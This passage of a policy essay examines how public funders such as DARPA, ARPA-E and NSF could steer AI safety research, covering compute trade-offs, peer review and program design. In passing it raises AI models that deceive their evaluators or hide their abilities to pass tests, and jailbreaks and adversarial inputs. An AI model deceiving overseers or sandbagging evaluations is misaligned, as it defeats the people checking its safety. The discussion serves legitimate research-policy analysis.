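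In the main example, the company starts with 50 percent of its computing power in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of their services, the company can keep the safety share at a constant 14.8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57.7 percent. It falls to 51 percent if the company does most of the extra safety research early, when customers lose less by giving up computing power and the research can protect against nearly all the remaining danger. Neither plan delays any capability.

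Capability research should also pay for the extra safety if customers would lose little from a delay. Their loss depends on how much computing power they could use once the company no longer needs it for capability research. In the main example, if they could use more than 63.5 percent of the total, they would lose a lot from a delay and should pay for the extra safety themselves. If they could use less, slowing capability research is a cheaper way to reduce risk.

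The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If extra services lose their value to customers quickly, it rises to 239.9 percent, so the computing power for extra safety research should come from capability research in every case. If they lose it slowly, the threshold falls to 42.9 percent. Capability research should also give up the computing power in every case if it starts with more than about 64 percent of the total. Gan notes that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to things other than serving paying customers, and concludes that extra safety research there should come from slowing capability work. But the 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 percent.

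Gan took the 75 percent figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not offer it as an estimate. The model also includes only one company and uses the 12-month limit to represent its rivals. In the main case, the danger ends when the company reaches its final level of capability. In a version where the danger continues, a comparable plan leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

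The most useful result for a research funder is that it helps to know beforehand whether safety work will also advance capability. Gan modeled a regulator who must choose fixed shares before learning how well safety research works. In ten of 13 scenarios, safety work had no effect on capability, and the fixed plan came within 0.28 percentage points of the best informed choice. In the other three, the loss was larger, as much as 5.9 points in the main case. Knowing beforehand whether safety work would speed up capability removed that loss, while knowing whether safety research was unproductive did not help. In the model, an informed regulator would buy more of the work that has both effects, because it reduces the delay and the cost to customers.

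A public grant avoids some of the trade-off because it can add to safety knowledge without using a company's computing power, but the company still has to use that knowledge.

### Prediction, wider use and delay

Premise 3 requires only that funders can sometimes foresee whether research is more likely to raise or lower risk. Polanyi's doubts about foresight apply to many proposals. A funder can't calculate a correlation for a technique nobody has invented, and a new idea in interpretability could raise or lower risk. But research on resisting jailbreaks is more likely to reduce misuse than research on cheaper training is. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of failures in AI agents, reports that safety training reduced the agents' vulnerability by substantially more than general capability gains would predict.

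It is less certain whether publicly funded results reach the systems people use. Training with human feedback reached customers easily because OpenAI ran both the research and the product. A university group has to persuade a company to adopt its method. None of these studies traces a method from a public grant to its use in a frontier model.

Another objection is that safer systems spread further. Suppose, for illustration, that a new method halves the accidents per thousand uses of an AI system, and its use triples as companies sell more of it. Total accidents then rise by half. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems could hold back capability, because companies can't make good use of systems they can't control. Solving those problems would remove that limit. The objection is strongest against work that makes a product reliable enough to sell, which companies have good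 reason to fund anyway, and much weaker against a test that could stop a release.

Delaying advanced AI can also cause deaths if the AI would cure diseases. Suppose it would save 1,000 lives a day, and that one day's delay lowers by one in a million the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people. The delay causes 1,000 deaths and prevents an expected 8,000. If it lowers the chance by only one in 80 million, it prevents an expected 100 deaths and does more harm than good. These figures are also invented, and people who accept them may still disagree about whether to act on such small probabilities.

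Gan's model measures the harm from delay only as lost services, so it can't be used to estimate how many lives delay would take. It does show that a company can do more safety research without delaying capability. A typical safety grant causes no delay either, unless it funds people who would otherwise have worked on the cures.

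## DARPA: program managers who choose the direction

DARPA largely lets its program managers, of whom there are about a hundred, choose what to study. A manager who decides that a neglected subject deserves attention can pay people to work on it without first persuading a panel of scientists. A different manager with the same budget would often have funded different research, so the first premise of the argument holds more clearly for DARPA than for most funders.

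The Eisenhower administration founded DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to protect the United States from technological surprises. The agency runs no laboratories. It pays universities and companies to do the research and expects others to take over whatever works.

### How a program is made

Program managers come from universities, companies and government, and usually stay three to five years. They have little reason to build a safe record, because they can't spend a career at the agency.

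To get a program approved, a manager must answer a set of questions named after George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* has eight of them, which in slightly shortened form are:

1. What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do it today, and where does current practice fall short?
3. What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed?
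4. Who cares, and what difference would success make?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long should it take?
8. Which midterm and final "exams" will show whether it works?

Suppose a manager wants a program on detecting deception by AI models. The answer to the second question might be that researchers compare a model's statements with known facts, a method that misses lies about anything the researchers can't check. The final exam might be to pick out the deceptive models among fifty that a separate team trained.

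A manager can answer the fifth question by explaining why the research might fail, and none of the eight questions directly covers what could go wrong if it succeeds. ARPA-H (2024), a health agency modeled on DARPA, added two questions to the list, one about equitable access and one about how a program might be misperceived or misused. DARPA could add the second with very little effort.

After approval, the manager publishes a solicitation and chooses among the proposals. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) explains that DARPA skips peer review because outside reviewers tend to mark down truly novel ideas. The manager then agrees on milestones with the winners and visits them regularly.

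A DARPA program from the late 2000s on chips that communicate by light had three phases. Teams had nine months to build and demonstrate the devices, then two years to design and validate networks connecting them. The last phase was for transferring the technology to industry or the military. Teams also had to set measurable milestones every six months. At the end of a phase, DARPA could drop a team that had fallen short, in what it calls a go/no-go decision. Some directors have applied these decisions more strictly than others.

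### Two dots don't make a program

*Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, a study by Fuchs first published in 2010, gives the best account of what managers do between these formal steps. Fuchs interviewed about fifty people who had worked on four chip technologies between 1992 and 2008, including DARPA managers, professors and company engineers.

One manager told Fuchs how he had started work on silicon-germanium, a material for faster chips. A researcher at UCLA showed him a graph of a promising effect with two data points. The manager said two points weren't enough to justify a program and asked for a third. It arrived the next day, and he sent the researcher a little money. He also called a scientist at IBM, learned that the company was looking at the same effect, and gave IBM about $2 million. Fuchs thinks the manager may have been the only person who knew what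 all the leading researchers were doing.

He could then introduce them to each other. DARPA required the researchers it funded to present their results at joint workshops, so scientists who would normally have guarded their early findings had to share some of them. DARPA's support also attracted other funders. The manager said that IBM had spent its own money because DARPA had, and a professor told Fuchs that NSF grants usually come "in a second wave", once DARPA has made an idea respectable.

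IBM was already studying silicon-germanium, so some of the $2 million may have paid for research the company would have done anyway. The connections between rival laboratories are less likely to have formed without DARPA, and they cost very little. But Fuchs chose technologies that had already reached production or looked likely to, so her study couldn't show how often the same efforts by program managers fail.

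Bringing researchers together can also make their work too similar. A professor who had attended one workshop complained to Fuchs that the companies there were "all doing the same thing". Some managers guard against this by funding rival approaches. One persuaded DARPA's director to let him fund six teams because he had no idea which would succeed, if any. This fits Collingridge's advice, and a safety program would need to do the same, since nobody yet knows which alignment techniques will still work in more capable models.

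### Overruling the reviewers

DARPA doesn't consult outside reviewers, so nobody can tell how often its managers' choices differ from those reviewers would have made. That comparison is possible at ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version of DARPA, which collects outside reviews of every full proposal. Its program directors, who do the same job as DARPA's managers, can still recommend proposals with poor scores, and the head of the agency nearly always accepts their recommendations.

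Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015 and 165 finished projects. For each program, they compared the funded proposals with the same number of proposals ranked highest by reviewers. A program on batteries for electric cars funded nine of 74 proposals. If one of the nine ranked tenth or lower on reviewers' scores, the director had promoted it over a proposal that reviewers preferred.

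| How proposals are ranked | Share of finished projects that directors had promoted |
|---|---|
| By average score | 55 percent |
| By lowest score | 52 percent |
| By highest score | 47 percent |

If directors had ignored the scores altogether, the share would have been closer to 69 percent, the rate at which ARPA-E rejected full proposals. They evidently gave reviewers some weight, since an extra point on the five-point scale was associated with a chance of winning 19 percentage points higher.

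Among proposals with the same average score, directors also favored those that divided the reviewers. One enthusiastic reviewer helped a proposal considerably, and for a given best score, a hostile reviewer did little harm. Proposals that reviewers called "creative" did better than their scores alone would predict.

The promoted projects performed about as well as the others, at least at first. Goldstein and Kearney made 15 comparisons of publications, patent applications and commercial progress, and 13 showed no significant difference. In the other two, projects whose lowest score was poor were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any of these outputs.

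But with only 165 projects, the study could have missed a sizable effect. Its main publication estimate is compatible with promoted projects being anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to publish to 9 points more likely. It also couldn't show what the rejected favorites would have achieved, and six years is too short to judge an agency that hopes to transform the energy system. Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E companies. The study is strong evidence that discretion changes a portfolio, but much weaker evidence that it improves one. The National Academies similarly found that directors chose 49 percent of projects against the reviewers' ranking, but this adds little because it came from the same two researchers.

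### Stopping a project

ARPA-E's directors rate each project green, yellow or red every quarter. They can end a project that misses important milestones, but only 25 of the 440 completed projects that the National Academies examined had ended early. A project rated red had a 66 percent chance of being red again the next quarter, and it still might run to its full term.

Directors adjust projects much more often than they cancel them. At least 45 percent of projects gained or lost a milestone, and the average project received an extra $0.2 million and half a year. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that directors made such changes more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money also produced less in the short term. Directors may have been good at spotting failures, or the cuts may have caused the failures.

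The power to stop a project is supposed to let funders take more risks. For a safety funder, stopping saves money when a technique doesn't work, but it helps less when a technique works well enough to be dangerous, because by then the researchers already know how to use it. The milestones would also have to measure danger, and ARPA-E's measure technical progress, cost and schedule.

### Where the model fits

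In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney concluded that this way of funding suits research with a practical mission, on technologies still early in their development, in fields where good ideas have trouble finding support. Technologies often improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach their limits. A program manager can do the most near the beginning, when a few grants may determine whether anyone explores an approach.

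By this standard, a DARPA-style program would be a poor way to make today's language models cheaper to run, because companies already have strong reasons to do that. It would suit some alignment research much better. Methods for checking whether a model is hiding its abilities, for example, are new, few companies could sell them, and the people with relevant skills are scattered across machine learning, security and psychology. But the final exam would be harder to set than for a battery, whose stored energy can be measured, because a model could pass a test for hidden abilities by hiding them well.

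### AI's first patron

DARPA's computing office did much to create AI as an academic field. Everett's *A Protean Technology* traces this to 1963, when J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran the office, funded Project MAC at MIT and a similar project at Stanford. Carnegie Mellon became another main center. Licklider preferred to pick able people and let them choose their own problems, so his choice of where to send money mattered more than any list of topics.

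The idea of AI began in the private sector, but the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) attributes the field's growth largely to public money, most of it from DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department. This history is very strong evidence for premise 2. Few other funders would have paid for research on this scale when computers were expensive and nobody had a product to sell. The funding also left the young field dependent on one patron's preferences.

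Those tastes changed around 1970. During the Vietnam War, Congress barred the military from funding research that lacked a direct and apparent relationship to a military function. The restriction, known as the Mansfield Amendment, was short-lived, but Fuchs argues that it had a lasting effect, making defense research more short-term. Heilmeier's questions date from the same period. He wanted concrete results by set dates and reviewed the agency's spending orders on that basis.

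The speech-understanding program of 1971 to 1976 shows that a system can meet a well-defined target and still have limited use. DARPA asked for a computer that could understand continuous speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an error rate below 10 percent. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system met the target with 1,011 words. It did so partly by accepting only a narrow range of sentences, so it was of little use to anyone who hadn't learned which sentences it accepted. DARPA did not fund the follow-on program that researchers wanted.

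When DARPA returned to speech recognition in the mid-1980s, its researchers now worked on shared recordings, and a government standards laboratory scored their systems on speech that wasn't used to develop them. Teams could see which techniques worked and couldn't easily exaggerate their own success. Shared tests like these later spread through much of AI. A program manager who funds a test, good or bad, can therefore direct far more research than the program pays for.

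### Strategic Computing

In 1983, DARPA began its largest attempt to push AI forward. Robert Kahn, who headed the computing office and had helped design the internet's basic protocols, wanted money for a broad base of computer research. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) opens by describing the program as "a source of patronage for his professional family". DARPA commissioned this history, which makes the book's frankness more convincing.

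Kahn's director, Robert Cooper, thought that a "technology base" would mean little to people outside computing. He wanted the program to promise particular military systems by particular dates, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. The plan became a pyramid with three applications at the top, one for each of the main services. These applications would create demand for better machine vision, speech recognition and reasoning, which would require faster computers and better chips.

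| Application | Military service | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Army | It followed a test road in Colorado, but shadows and changing light confused its vision |
| Pilot's Associate, an automated assistant in the cockpit | Air Force | It worked in flight simulators and never became standard equipment |
| Battle management | Navy | Software helped staff at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters plan with the ships available |

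According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, the program lasted ten years and cost a billion dollars. It helped advance computers that run many processors at once, but it did not produce the machine intelligence that Kahn and Cooper had promised. The parts of the pyramid developed more or less separately, so a new chip rarely arrived in time to help the vehicle. In 1987, Jacob Schwartz took over the computing office and cut AI research sharply, because he believed the agency should wait for technologies that were ready to advance. The program had lost much of its original ambition long before it ended in 1993.

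The commentator Gwern suggests in *ARPA and SCI* that many of SCI's goals were premature. This seems right, since later DARPA programs contributed to driverless cars and Apple's Siri once researchers had better sensors, more computing power and more data. Timing therefore also limits what any program manager can do. A billion dollars could pay hundreds of people to keep working on a problem, but it could not supply techniques that depended on computers thousands of times faster.

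The computer scientist Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points to other ways the money might have been spent. Tim Berners-Lee was developing the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no financial support. Few people in 1983 could have made a good case for DARPA to fund networking instead, though the case is easy to make in hindsight.

In 1984, Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group of computer scientists, warned of one of the program's dangers, that the military would rely on AI for decisions in situations its designers could not anticipate. They objected to DARPA's goals as well as its optimism about reaching them. No formal step in the program's approval required anyone to answer them.

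### Explaining and hardening AI systems

DARPA has also funded research that now counts as safety research. Its Explainable AI program ran from 2017 to 2021 under David Gunning and later Matt Turek. It paid 11 teams to build systems that could explain their outputs to users, and another team to study the psychology of explanation. Neural networks were becoming accurate enough for military use, but an analyst who received a warning from one usually couldn't tell what had caused the warning. In 2018, DARPA announced a campaign to spend more than $2 billion on AI over several years, with explanation as one of its themes.

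Each team had to test its explanations on people. In a 2021 retrospective, Gunning, Turek and two colleagues reported that users preferred systems that provided explanations. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and were most useful when the AI was wrong. They could also hurt performance by giving users too much to think about. Two of the four had managed the program, so the retrospective was not an independent evaluation, but it did include unfavorable findings.

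The program's goals suited its customer better than they suited AI safety as a whole. Everett expected explanations to let users trust AI, and an officer who doesn't trust a system won't use it. For safety, it matters more whether the explanation is true. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a model's parameters and found that some popular methods for highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the model still gave nearly the same picture. A user could find such a picture persuasive and learn nothing about the model. Someone who wants to catch a deceptive model has to test whether the explanation is true, and user satisfaction doesn't measure that.

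It is also hard to say how much DARPA contributed to the later growth in explainable AI. At about the same time, European data-protection law gave companies a reason to explain automated decisions, and neural networks were spreading into medicine and banking. The program probably made the subject more respectable, as Fuchs's interviewees said of chips, but other people would have taken it up without it.

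DARPA announced a second program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, in 2019. It dealt with inputs altered to fool a model, such as a printed pattern that stops a camera system from recognizing a vehicle. Many published defenses had failed as soon as an attacker knew how they worked, so DARPA funded ways to test defenses as well as the defenses themselves. Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research worked on a testbed, a software toolbox and a set of images containing such patterns, and released them publicly.

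IBM released the toolbox in 2018, before the program began, and DARPA later paid to extend it. This was a sensible use of public funds, because it is hard to make money by maintaining public testing tools. However, the program's examples came mostly from vision and other sensors, and its tools can't show whether a language model will follow a harmful instruction buried in a long document.

### A fast design with few brakes

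A manager who saw a gap in safety research could probably fill it sooner than a committee, which would first have to agree that the gap existed. At ARPA-E, program directors usually spend their first 12 to 18 months designing a program and soliciting projects, while also managing projects they inherited. The National Academies found no sign that changing directors harmed projects already under way, although 70 percent of projects had at least one such change.

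The armed forces have good reasons to fund research that makes AI robust and controllable, because a commander has no use for a weapon that ignores orders or mistakes a bus for a tank. But they also want weapons that work, and a method for keeping an AI system obedient is equally useful to a government that gives it unlawful orders. Harms without a military victim, such as a chatbot that encourages delusions, have no obvious sponsor at DARPA. Secrecy also limits the value of safety research, since a result won't make other developers' models safer if they can't read it. Under Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, the agency classified more of its research and restricted the participation of foreigners, and the share of its money going to university researchers fell by nearly half.

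The managers' freedom is also less attractive when mistakes hurt outsiders. ARPA-E's directors were willing to back a proposal that one reviewer loved and another disliked. This is reasonable for a new battery, because the worst likely result is some wasted money. But if the proposal is to train an AI system to break into computer networks on its own, the reviewer who gives it the lowest score may be the only one who has noticed the danger. A safer version of the DARPA model could let managers keep the right to promote unpopular ideas, but give a separate reviewer the power to stop or change a program because of the harm its success might cause.

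DARPA left speech research for about a decade before returning to it. Alignment research might fare worse if its program closed after four years, because DARPA relies on industry or the armed forces to continue the work it starts, and the most useful safety results may have no buyer. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which borrowed much of DARPA's design, has the same problem. NSF could provide the second wave that Fuchs's professor described, but managers would do better to arrange this before their programs begin, while they still have money to offer.

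## The National Science Foundation: solicitations and peer review

NSF gives its staff less freedom than DARPA does. Outside scientists review most proposals, and the agency presents its awards as the results of an open contest. Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, separates calls in which researchers follow their own curiosity from calls in which NSF names a goal. Brian Stone is performing the duties of NSF's director, so his distinction is close to official policy. It is less sharp than it sounds, because NSF staff steer research in both kinds of call by deciding which programs exist, what is eligible and who reviews the proposals.

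### From a program to an award

Officials divide the money long before a review panel meets, and the panel compares only the proposals in front of it. NSF's total AI funding hardly changed between 2024 and the 2026 budget request. But *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of that request, proposed cutting the computing directorate's AI funding by 17 percent, from $342 million to $285 million. It also proposed raising biology's from $20 million to $50 million and the geosciences' from about $2 million to $24 million. These changes would have moved money from people who study AI itself toward people who use it in other sciences, without any review panel comparing the two.

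Program staff then write the solicitation and return ineligible proposals without review. Since December 2025, they may also return proposals that describe the planned research in too little detail to judge.

The program officer, NSF's counterpart to a program manager, also picks the reviewers. Applicants can suggest reviewers to use or avoid, but the officer can ignore these suggestions. NSF used to require at least three reviews of most proposals. NSF's staff memo *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025) lowered the minimum to two and allows an NSF employee to write one of them if the officer can't get a second from outside. At the time, the agency had lost many staff and had a backlog from a 43-day government shutdown. McKenzie (2026), in *FYI science policy briefs*, reports that some critics fear NSF will now choose worse proposals.

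FASEB's *Washington Update* reports that an NSF official has said reviewers are hard to recruit in small fields and fast-moving ones. Alignment research is a small, fast-moving field, and many of the people who know it best work for AI companies. A program officer who can't find two alignment experts may turn to a roboticist or a statistician, who will judge the proposal by the standards of another field.

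NSF asks all reviewers to apply two criteria. "Intellectual merit" is a project's potential to advance knowledge, and "broader impacts" is its potential to benefit society. In practice the first counts for more. The National Science Board's *Merit Review For a Changing Landscape* (2025) reports that 61 percent of respondents put more weight on intellectual merit, 34 percent weighed the two equally and 5 percent put more weight on broader impacts. The Board wants to rename the second criterion "societal benefits", which would describe it more accurately, since neither criterion covers harm. A proposal to halve the cost of training a large model could do well on both, because it would be technically interesting and would let more universities take part in AI research.

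High scores don't guarantee an award. In fiscal year 2010, NSF funded 4,560 proposals whose average review fell between "very good" and "excellent" and declined 6,318 others in the same range, according to a House Science Committee hearing charter (2011). Reviewers advise, the program officer recommends, and a division director normally decides. Officers can also consider how a project fits with their other awards, so two officers with the same reviews might reasonably recommend different proposals.

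The 2025 memo gave officers more of this discretion. They can now recommend an award without a panel discussion, and panelists can no longer insist on discussing a proposal an officer has set aside. The Board's report, published at about the same time, instead calls for NSF to build its portfolio strategically at the agency level, which would give NSF's leaders more power. It also calls for more detailed reviews, whereas the memo limits most panel summaries to five sentences, as COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report* points out.

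OMB's proposed grant rule would move grant decisions higher still, to political appointees. Van Deelen (2026) reports in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* that the proposal drew more than 340,000 public comments and that in November 2026 NSF shelved a plan to align its own process with the rule.

### How well reviewers choose

Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers can reliably pick out the best science, and most of it comes from medicine. If they could, officials would have a good reason to defer to them.

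In 1981, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon published an experiment with 150 NSF proposals, half of which the agency had funded. They sent the proposals to new reviewers, whose scores would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, whereas coin tosses would have reversed half. Gläser and Laudel's comparison with random selection therefore seems too harsh, although a quarter is still a substantial share.

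Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, found even less agreement. They recruited 43 experienced reviewers to assess 25 cancer research applications in panels modeled on NIH's. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were, on average, no closer than two scores for different applications. All 25 projects had eventually won NIH money, so the experiment shows that reviewers can't rank good proposals consistently, though they may still be able to tell good proposals from bad ones.

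*Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) tested whether peer-review scores predict the results of funded research. Li and Agha examined more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, and adjusted for each scientist's earlier publications, past grants, institution and career stage. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7 percent fewer publications, 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer follow-on patents. Reviewers evidently learned something from the proposals that the applicants' records didn't show. But Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalyzed the grants with scores in the top fifth and found that scores predicted productivity poorly within that group. NSF expects a funding rate of 7 percent under the 2027 request, so its officers would be choosing within that range.

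Reviewers can also be consistently wrong in one direction. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau and colleagues ran a real competition for small grants at a medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 anonymous proposals to each of 142 researchers, which produced 2,130 scores. They measured each proposal's novelty by counting the pairs of its keywords that had never appeared together in earlier papers. Highly novel proposals received lower scores, as did proposals close to the reviewer's own expertise. The study did not measure what the projects later achieved, so some of the novel proposals may have deserved their low scores.

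A paper that Stone cites supports the worry about caution. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied more than 100,000 NIH grants and found that scientists who had taken more risks were less likely to have their grants renewed. Stone proposes giving reviewers "golden tickets" that would let one reviewer rescue a proposal the panel would reject. His list of experiments doesn't include a ticket that would let one worried reviewer send a proposal for a safety check.

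For *New Science's Report on the NSF*, Faherty (2026) interviewed dozens of scientists about such reforms and concluded that nobody has good evidence on whether reviewers or program officers should have more power. In October 2026, NSF announced an Office of Metascience to test different ways of reviewing and funding research. The office could learn a lot about which method produces more citations, but it would have to choose to measure whether the funded research made anyone safer, which none of the studies above did.

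### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, NSF offered $20 million for research on the safety of systems that use machine learning. Its two private partners were Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which advised Good Ventures on grants. Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for the program, which would leave NSF to pay about $15 million.

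NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* solicitation (2023) defines safety fairly broadly. The definition covers crashes and wrong predictions, but also "silent failures", such as a model that is unjustifiably confident about unfamiliar data or one that competently achieves an objective nobody intended. The second example is an alignment failure, although NSF didn't use the word. The solicitation also lists methods for inspecting a model's internal logic, which is interpretability research.

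NSF required every applicant to state precisely what it would mean for the whole system to be safe, and under what conditions. Applicants also had to propose a technique for checking how far the system met that standard, and then test the technique. NSF accepted that proving a system safe for every possible input might be impossible, so it let applicants rely instead on data generated systematically from realistic but pessimistic conditions.

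A team working on delivery robots could meet these terms without much trouble. It might promise that a robot will stay at least a meter from pedestrians, in daylight and at walking speed, with a stated probability of error. A team trying to detect deception in a chatbot would struggle, because it would need a precise definition of deception, a way to know what the model believes, and a list of the conditions under which people will use the chatbot. Both projects are about safety, but in the second, researchers are still working out what to measure. Stone has since promised that when NSF gives direction it will "specify the objective, never the method". The 2023 call shows how hard that is, because a demand for guarantees favors researchers whose methods can supply them.

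NSF also explicitly excluded proposals to make a system safer mainly by improving its accuracy on standard tasks. This was a sensible rule, written a year before Ren and colleagues showed how closely scores on many safety tests correlate with general capability. But it is less strict than it looks, because a new way of reading a model's internal workings would have been eligible even if companies could use it to build stronger models.

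NSF also excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, which ruled out most work on jailbreaks. It may have done so because it already had a large cybersecurity program. Still, Ren and colleagues' results make resistance to jailbreaks a good candidate for public money.

NSF announced the first 11 projects later in 2023, at a cost of $10.9 million.

| Main subject | Projects | Example |
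|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and other autonomous machines | 4 | Stress-testing self-driving software with rare but realistic scenarios (University of Virginia) |
| Systems that learn by trial and error | 2 | Adding safety guarantees to such learning (Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State) |
| Unfamiliar data or surroundings | 2 | Detecting inputs unlike those a model has learned from (Wisconsin) |
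| Generative AI | 2 | Mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT won't stray from intended behavior (Harvard) |
| Power systems | 1 | Preparing grids for rare events (Virginia Tech and Berkeley) |

None of the 11 summaries mentions interpretability, although NSF had invited work on it. Reviewers may have rejected such proposals, or few people may have written them. NSF was also probably preparing the call well before ChatGPT appeared, when people were more likely to take "learning-enabled system" to mean a car than a chatbot.

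The second and last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the program. Its grants ran for three or four years, so the first are now ending. If these researchers behave like the British grantees Madsen and Nielsen studied, many will now leave the subject. NSF required all grantees to meet yearly, to create a community that might outlast the program. The meetings were cheap and sensible, but it is hard to sustain a community with only two rounds of awards.

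### A private partner in a public program

A foundation that contributed $5 million helped set the research topic for about $15 million of public money, which NSF could have spent on other computing research. Moskovitz, one of the foundation's funders, was also an early investor in Anthropic, a company that publicly funded safety research might help or embarrass.

As precautions, NSF put both partners' logos on the solicitation, ran the peer review and made the awards itself. The partners could only observe, with access to proposals, panel summaries and anonymized reviews. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid. These rules are good protection against a donor who wants to steer a grant to a friend. They protect less against a donor's influence on the choice of subject, which was made before the rules applied.

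The partnership let Open Philanthropy influence NSF, but NSF's staff and the researchers who usually apply there influenced the program at least as much. Open Philanthropy made its grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, but most of the first awards went to research on robots, vehicles and control. A donor worried mainly about language models could have funded more of the research it wanted by giving money to researchers directly.

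NSF could make such partnerships easier to defend by publishing who proposed the subject, what else the agency considered and why it thought this was a better use of its own share of the money. The solicitation gives reasons for caring about safety but doesn't compare the program with alternatives. NSF already publishes its partners' names, so it would give up little by adding a page of reasons.

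### Research institutes with sponsors

NSF started its National AI Research Institutes in fiscal year 2019 to connect universities with government agencies, companies and nonprofits. A typical institute receives about $20 million over five years, as much as the whole Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. NSF publishes a list of themes, many of which have a partner that has agreed to share the cost. Reviewers then compare the teams that apply under each theme.

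The 2023 round of seven institutes shows how funding partners affect the choice of subjects. The Department of Agriculture paid for one on farming and forestry in a changing climate. The Department of Homeland Security and IBM helped pay for one on cybersecurity, and the Education Department's research arm shared the cost of two on teaching. The institute on trustworthy AI, led by the University of Maryland, received money from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

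Partners have already influenced what the reviewers will see, so they don't need to overrule them. This is a reasonable way to find research that somebody will use, but it favors subjects that have a sponsor. Amazon, Google, Intel and Accenture also helped fund the 2021 round, and Capital One and Intel helped fund the 2025 round. A company is unlikely to fund an institute whose main purpose is to find flaws in its products.

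### X-Labs

In May 2026, NSF announced $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, independent research organizations with full-time staff. Adam Russell, who runs the program, worked at DARPA and two agencies modeled on it. He told Ruiz (2026), in *A New Model for Science Funding*, that he wanted to bet on teams instead of projects.

NSF funds X-Labs through other transactions, a flexible alternative to grants and contracts. In the first version of the call, NSF offered each chosen team up to $1.5 million for a preparatory phase of nine to twelve months. The best teams would then get up to $50 million a year for two or three years, with payments tied to milestones each team negotiates with NSF. A single X-Lab could therefore receive two and a half times the entire budget of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems every year.

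| Type of funding | Who sets the subject | Who chooses the winners |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NSF grant | Applicants, within a program | Program officer and division director, advised by reviewers |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF, with two private partners | The same NSF officials |
| AI Research Institutes | NSF and its co-funders, theme by theme | NSF, advised by reviewers of each theme |
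| X-Labs | NSF names a topic and the team proposes a mission within it | An agreements officer, using a ranking by NSF staff |

Outside experts play a smaller role in X-Labs. NSF evaluates the written proposals and invites some teams to present. Outside experts and federal employees then write individual comments, NSF's technical team ranks the teams, and an agreements officer makes the final selection, trying to balance the group. This gives officials more freedom to back an idea that a panel would find too strange, but it also leaves applicants unsure how they will be judged. In mid-2026, with proposals on one topic due within weeks, NSF had not yet written the criteria for the $50 million phase, according to R&D World's *NSF’s $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, is among the critics quoted in Physics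 World's *National Science Foundation's X-Labs initiative draws fire as 'terrible idea'* (2026).

An X-Lab must also be independent of any parent institution, control its own hiring, spending and research direction, and make decisions "in days not weeks". A university that hosts a team at first must give up its say by the second phase. This independence can spare researchers long waits for university approval, but it also removes people who might have objected to a dangerous project. NSF requires each team to plan for protecting its data and inventions from theft and foreign influence, but not for harm the technology could cause when its intended customers use it.

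NSF has named five topics, one of which is now called "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems". According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF X-Labs Initiative*, the aim is to develop systems that can perceive, act and learn in complex physical environments. Most of the first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants were meant to make these kinds of systems safe, whereas the new topic is mainly capability research. Proposals are due in February 2027.

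Safety research could still become an X-Labs topic, since NSF asked the public in September 2026 to suggest more topics. Russell might be receptive, because he helped set up the government office that tests AI models. A proposal on alignment would also benefit from NSF's rule against funding technologies that already attract substantial private investment. But NSF looks for topics where American competitiveness is at stake, and it wants teams to produce a platform that private investors will support. It also excludes projects whose main purpose is to build a testbed. A team wanting to build shared facilities for testing dangerous behavior in AI models would have to present them as a step toward something it could sell.

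## Missions as a way to direct research

In mission-oriented funding, officials start from a public goal and pay for research in any field that might help reach it. The standard example is the Apollo program. In 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. NASA did so in July 1969, and the public could see on television that it had succeeded.

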